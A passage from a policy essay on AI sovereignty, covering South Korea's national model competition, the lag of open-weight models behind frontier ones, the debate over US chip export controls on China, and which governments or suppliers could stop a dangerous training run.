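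The omission caused disputes as the first decision approached. The head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one, because some of the weights looked similar. He apologised after Upstage opened its training records to outside experts. Naver Cloud's case was harder to defend, because its model used a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, with weights almost identical to those of a Qwen encoder. Naver said the encoder was a standard component it could replace, and that the core language model was its own.

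In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud from the competition, although its overall score was high enough to continue. It ruled that teams could use published designs but had to train their own weights from scratch. It also eliminated NC AI for a low score. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage continued, and the ministry later added a fourth team, Motif Technologies.

The ruling was sensible if the ministry wanted to know whether Korean engineers could build every important part of a model, since anyone can attach a working encoder that somebody else trained. It was much less useful as a test of dependence on foreign suppliers. Alibaba could not have withdrawn the encoder from Naver, just as Canada could not recover the plutonium from CIRUS. But the teams that passed still trained on imported Nvidia chips, and the US government could stop the next shipment.

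### How long a lead lasts

A country that adapts open-weight models also needs developers to keep publishing good ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, but warned against generalising from that result. If these estimates hold, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January would become available between May and August to anyone who can run an open model.

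A lead of a few months can still be valuable, because software companies can use the time to repair the flaws a new model finds. But it is a poor substitute for preventing the model's spread. It also doesn't indicate when an open model will match frontier models' capabilities on biological weapons, because developers may remove some dangerous knowledge from an open model before releasing it.

The gap could grow. Most of the strongest open models come from China, and the November rule could slow their release, as Moonshot's warning that it may need more than a year between major releases suggests. Beijing or the companies might also decide to stop publishing the best weights. A country that depends on Qwen would then be left with the version it had while its competitors' models improved.

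### Did chip controls slow China down?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired. They say the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tighter restrictions, as DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models approached the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They argue that Washington may have sped this up by forcing China to build a cheap, open and self-sufficient industry, whose products China then gave away.

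Their figures for the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter are not directly comparable, because the 2% for late 2024 is a share of all traffic and the 61% for 2026 is a share of usage among the top models only. OpenRouter's own study, published in December 2025, found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over the previous year and reached nearly 30% in their best weeks. That is still fast growth, but OpenRouter's users are mostly developers comparing many models, often on price, and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

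Supporters of the controls can cite Huawei's total output, which remains far behind Nvidia's, and the November rule's immediate effect on Chinese developers' plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

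If that study is right, it weakens Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument considerably, because models trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips are not evidence that China has a self-sufficient industry. They can still be evidence that the controls leaked, but that is a different criticism, and the remedy is to enforce the controls better or, if nobody can enforce them, to abandon them. Progress in models is also weak evidence of progress in chips, because better methods, distillation and rented computing can narrow the gap in models while Chinese chip factories remain years behind.

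The controls probably hastened China's effort to make its own chips, as its factories' switch to local equipment suggests. But Beijing has wanted independence in critical technologies since at least 2006, so it would have spent heavily on chips anyway. It is very hard to say how much sooner China will succeed because of the controls, which also deny it the best chipmaking tools.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce Department official for export controls, defended the H200 sales in January as good for American technology. The chips in Hong Kong are a setback for both. Washington offered better chips than Chinese factories could make, and Beijing turned most of them away. Once a buyer expects another cut-off, a supplier can't restore the buyer's dependence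 just by selling again. This supports Graylin and Rosenwasser's view that a threat does lasting harm, but it also gives reason to doubt that lifting the controls now would slow Huawei much.

A fairer test of the controls is only beginning. Until November 2026 Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so their earlier successes came under incomplete restrictions. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027 without those data centres and with few smuggled chips, the case against the controls will be much stronger. If they fall a year or more behind, the controls will have given the United States some time, though it would still have to use that time well.

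### Who could stop a dangerous training run?

A developer in South Korea, which depends on imported chips, might begin training a model that its own engineers think may help people make pathogens. The Korean government could order the data centre to stop if it knew of the danger and had the legal power to do so. The United States could threaten to withhold future chips. That might persuade Korean officials, but the chips already installed would keep running and could finish a large training run within weeks. If the developer were renting chips from an American cloud company, the company could end the run within minutes.

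The supplier's threat is strongest against a country that wants to keep growing. South Korea needs new chips every year or two to stay competitive, much as Taiwan needed fuel for its reactors. It also relies on the United States for its defence. A small group that has one adequate cluster and doesn't plan to expand would have little reason to fear the threat.

A state that adapts open weights is harder for outsiders to stop. Training the 32-billion-weight model on another billion tokens takes one server 17 hours, far below the November rule's limit of about 750 chips and every compute threshold in American or European law. The original developer cannot recall the weights, and a chip supplier would probably never notice the job. The local government could intervene if somebody reported the training, and so could a cloud company that monitored its customers' activity. The best chance to prevent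 harm is earlier, when the original developer is deciding whether to publish the weights and the government that licenses the developer can still block publication.

The third kind of state could design and make every chip, machine and model at home. Only its own government could stop a run there by law. Other countries would have to persuade it, offer it a deal or make threats unrelated to AI, and it might be able to threaten them in return. China still needs foreign tools to make its chips, but it already refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out.

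No country has reached this position yet. The United States designs the best chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan on Dutch machines, so a blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of most new American AI chips. China could lose access to foreign parts and maintenance for its chip factories. Losing these supplies would not interrupt a training run that had already started. If DeepSeek were training a dangerous model on its own chips in Inner Mongolia, the US government could make later models harder to build, but only the Chinese government could order the company to stop the run.
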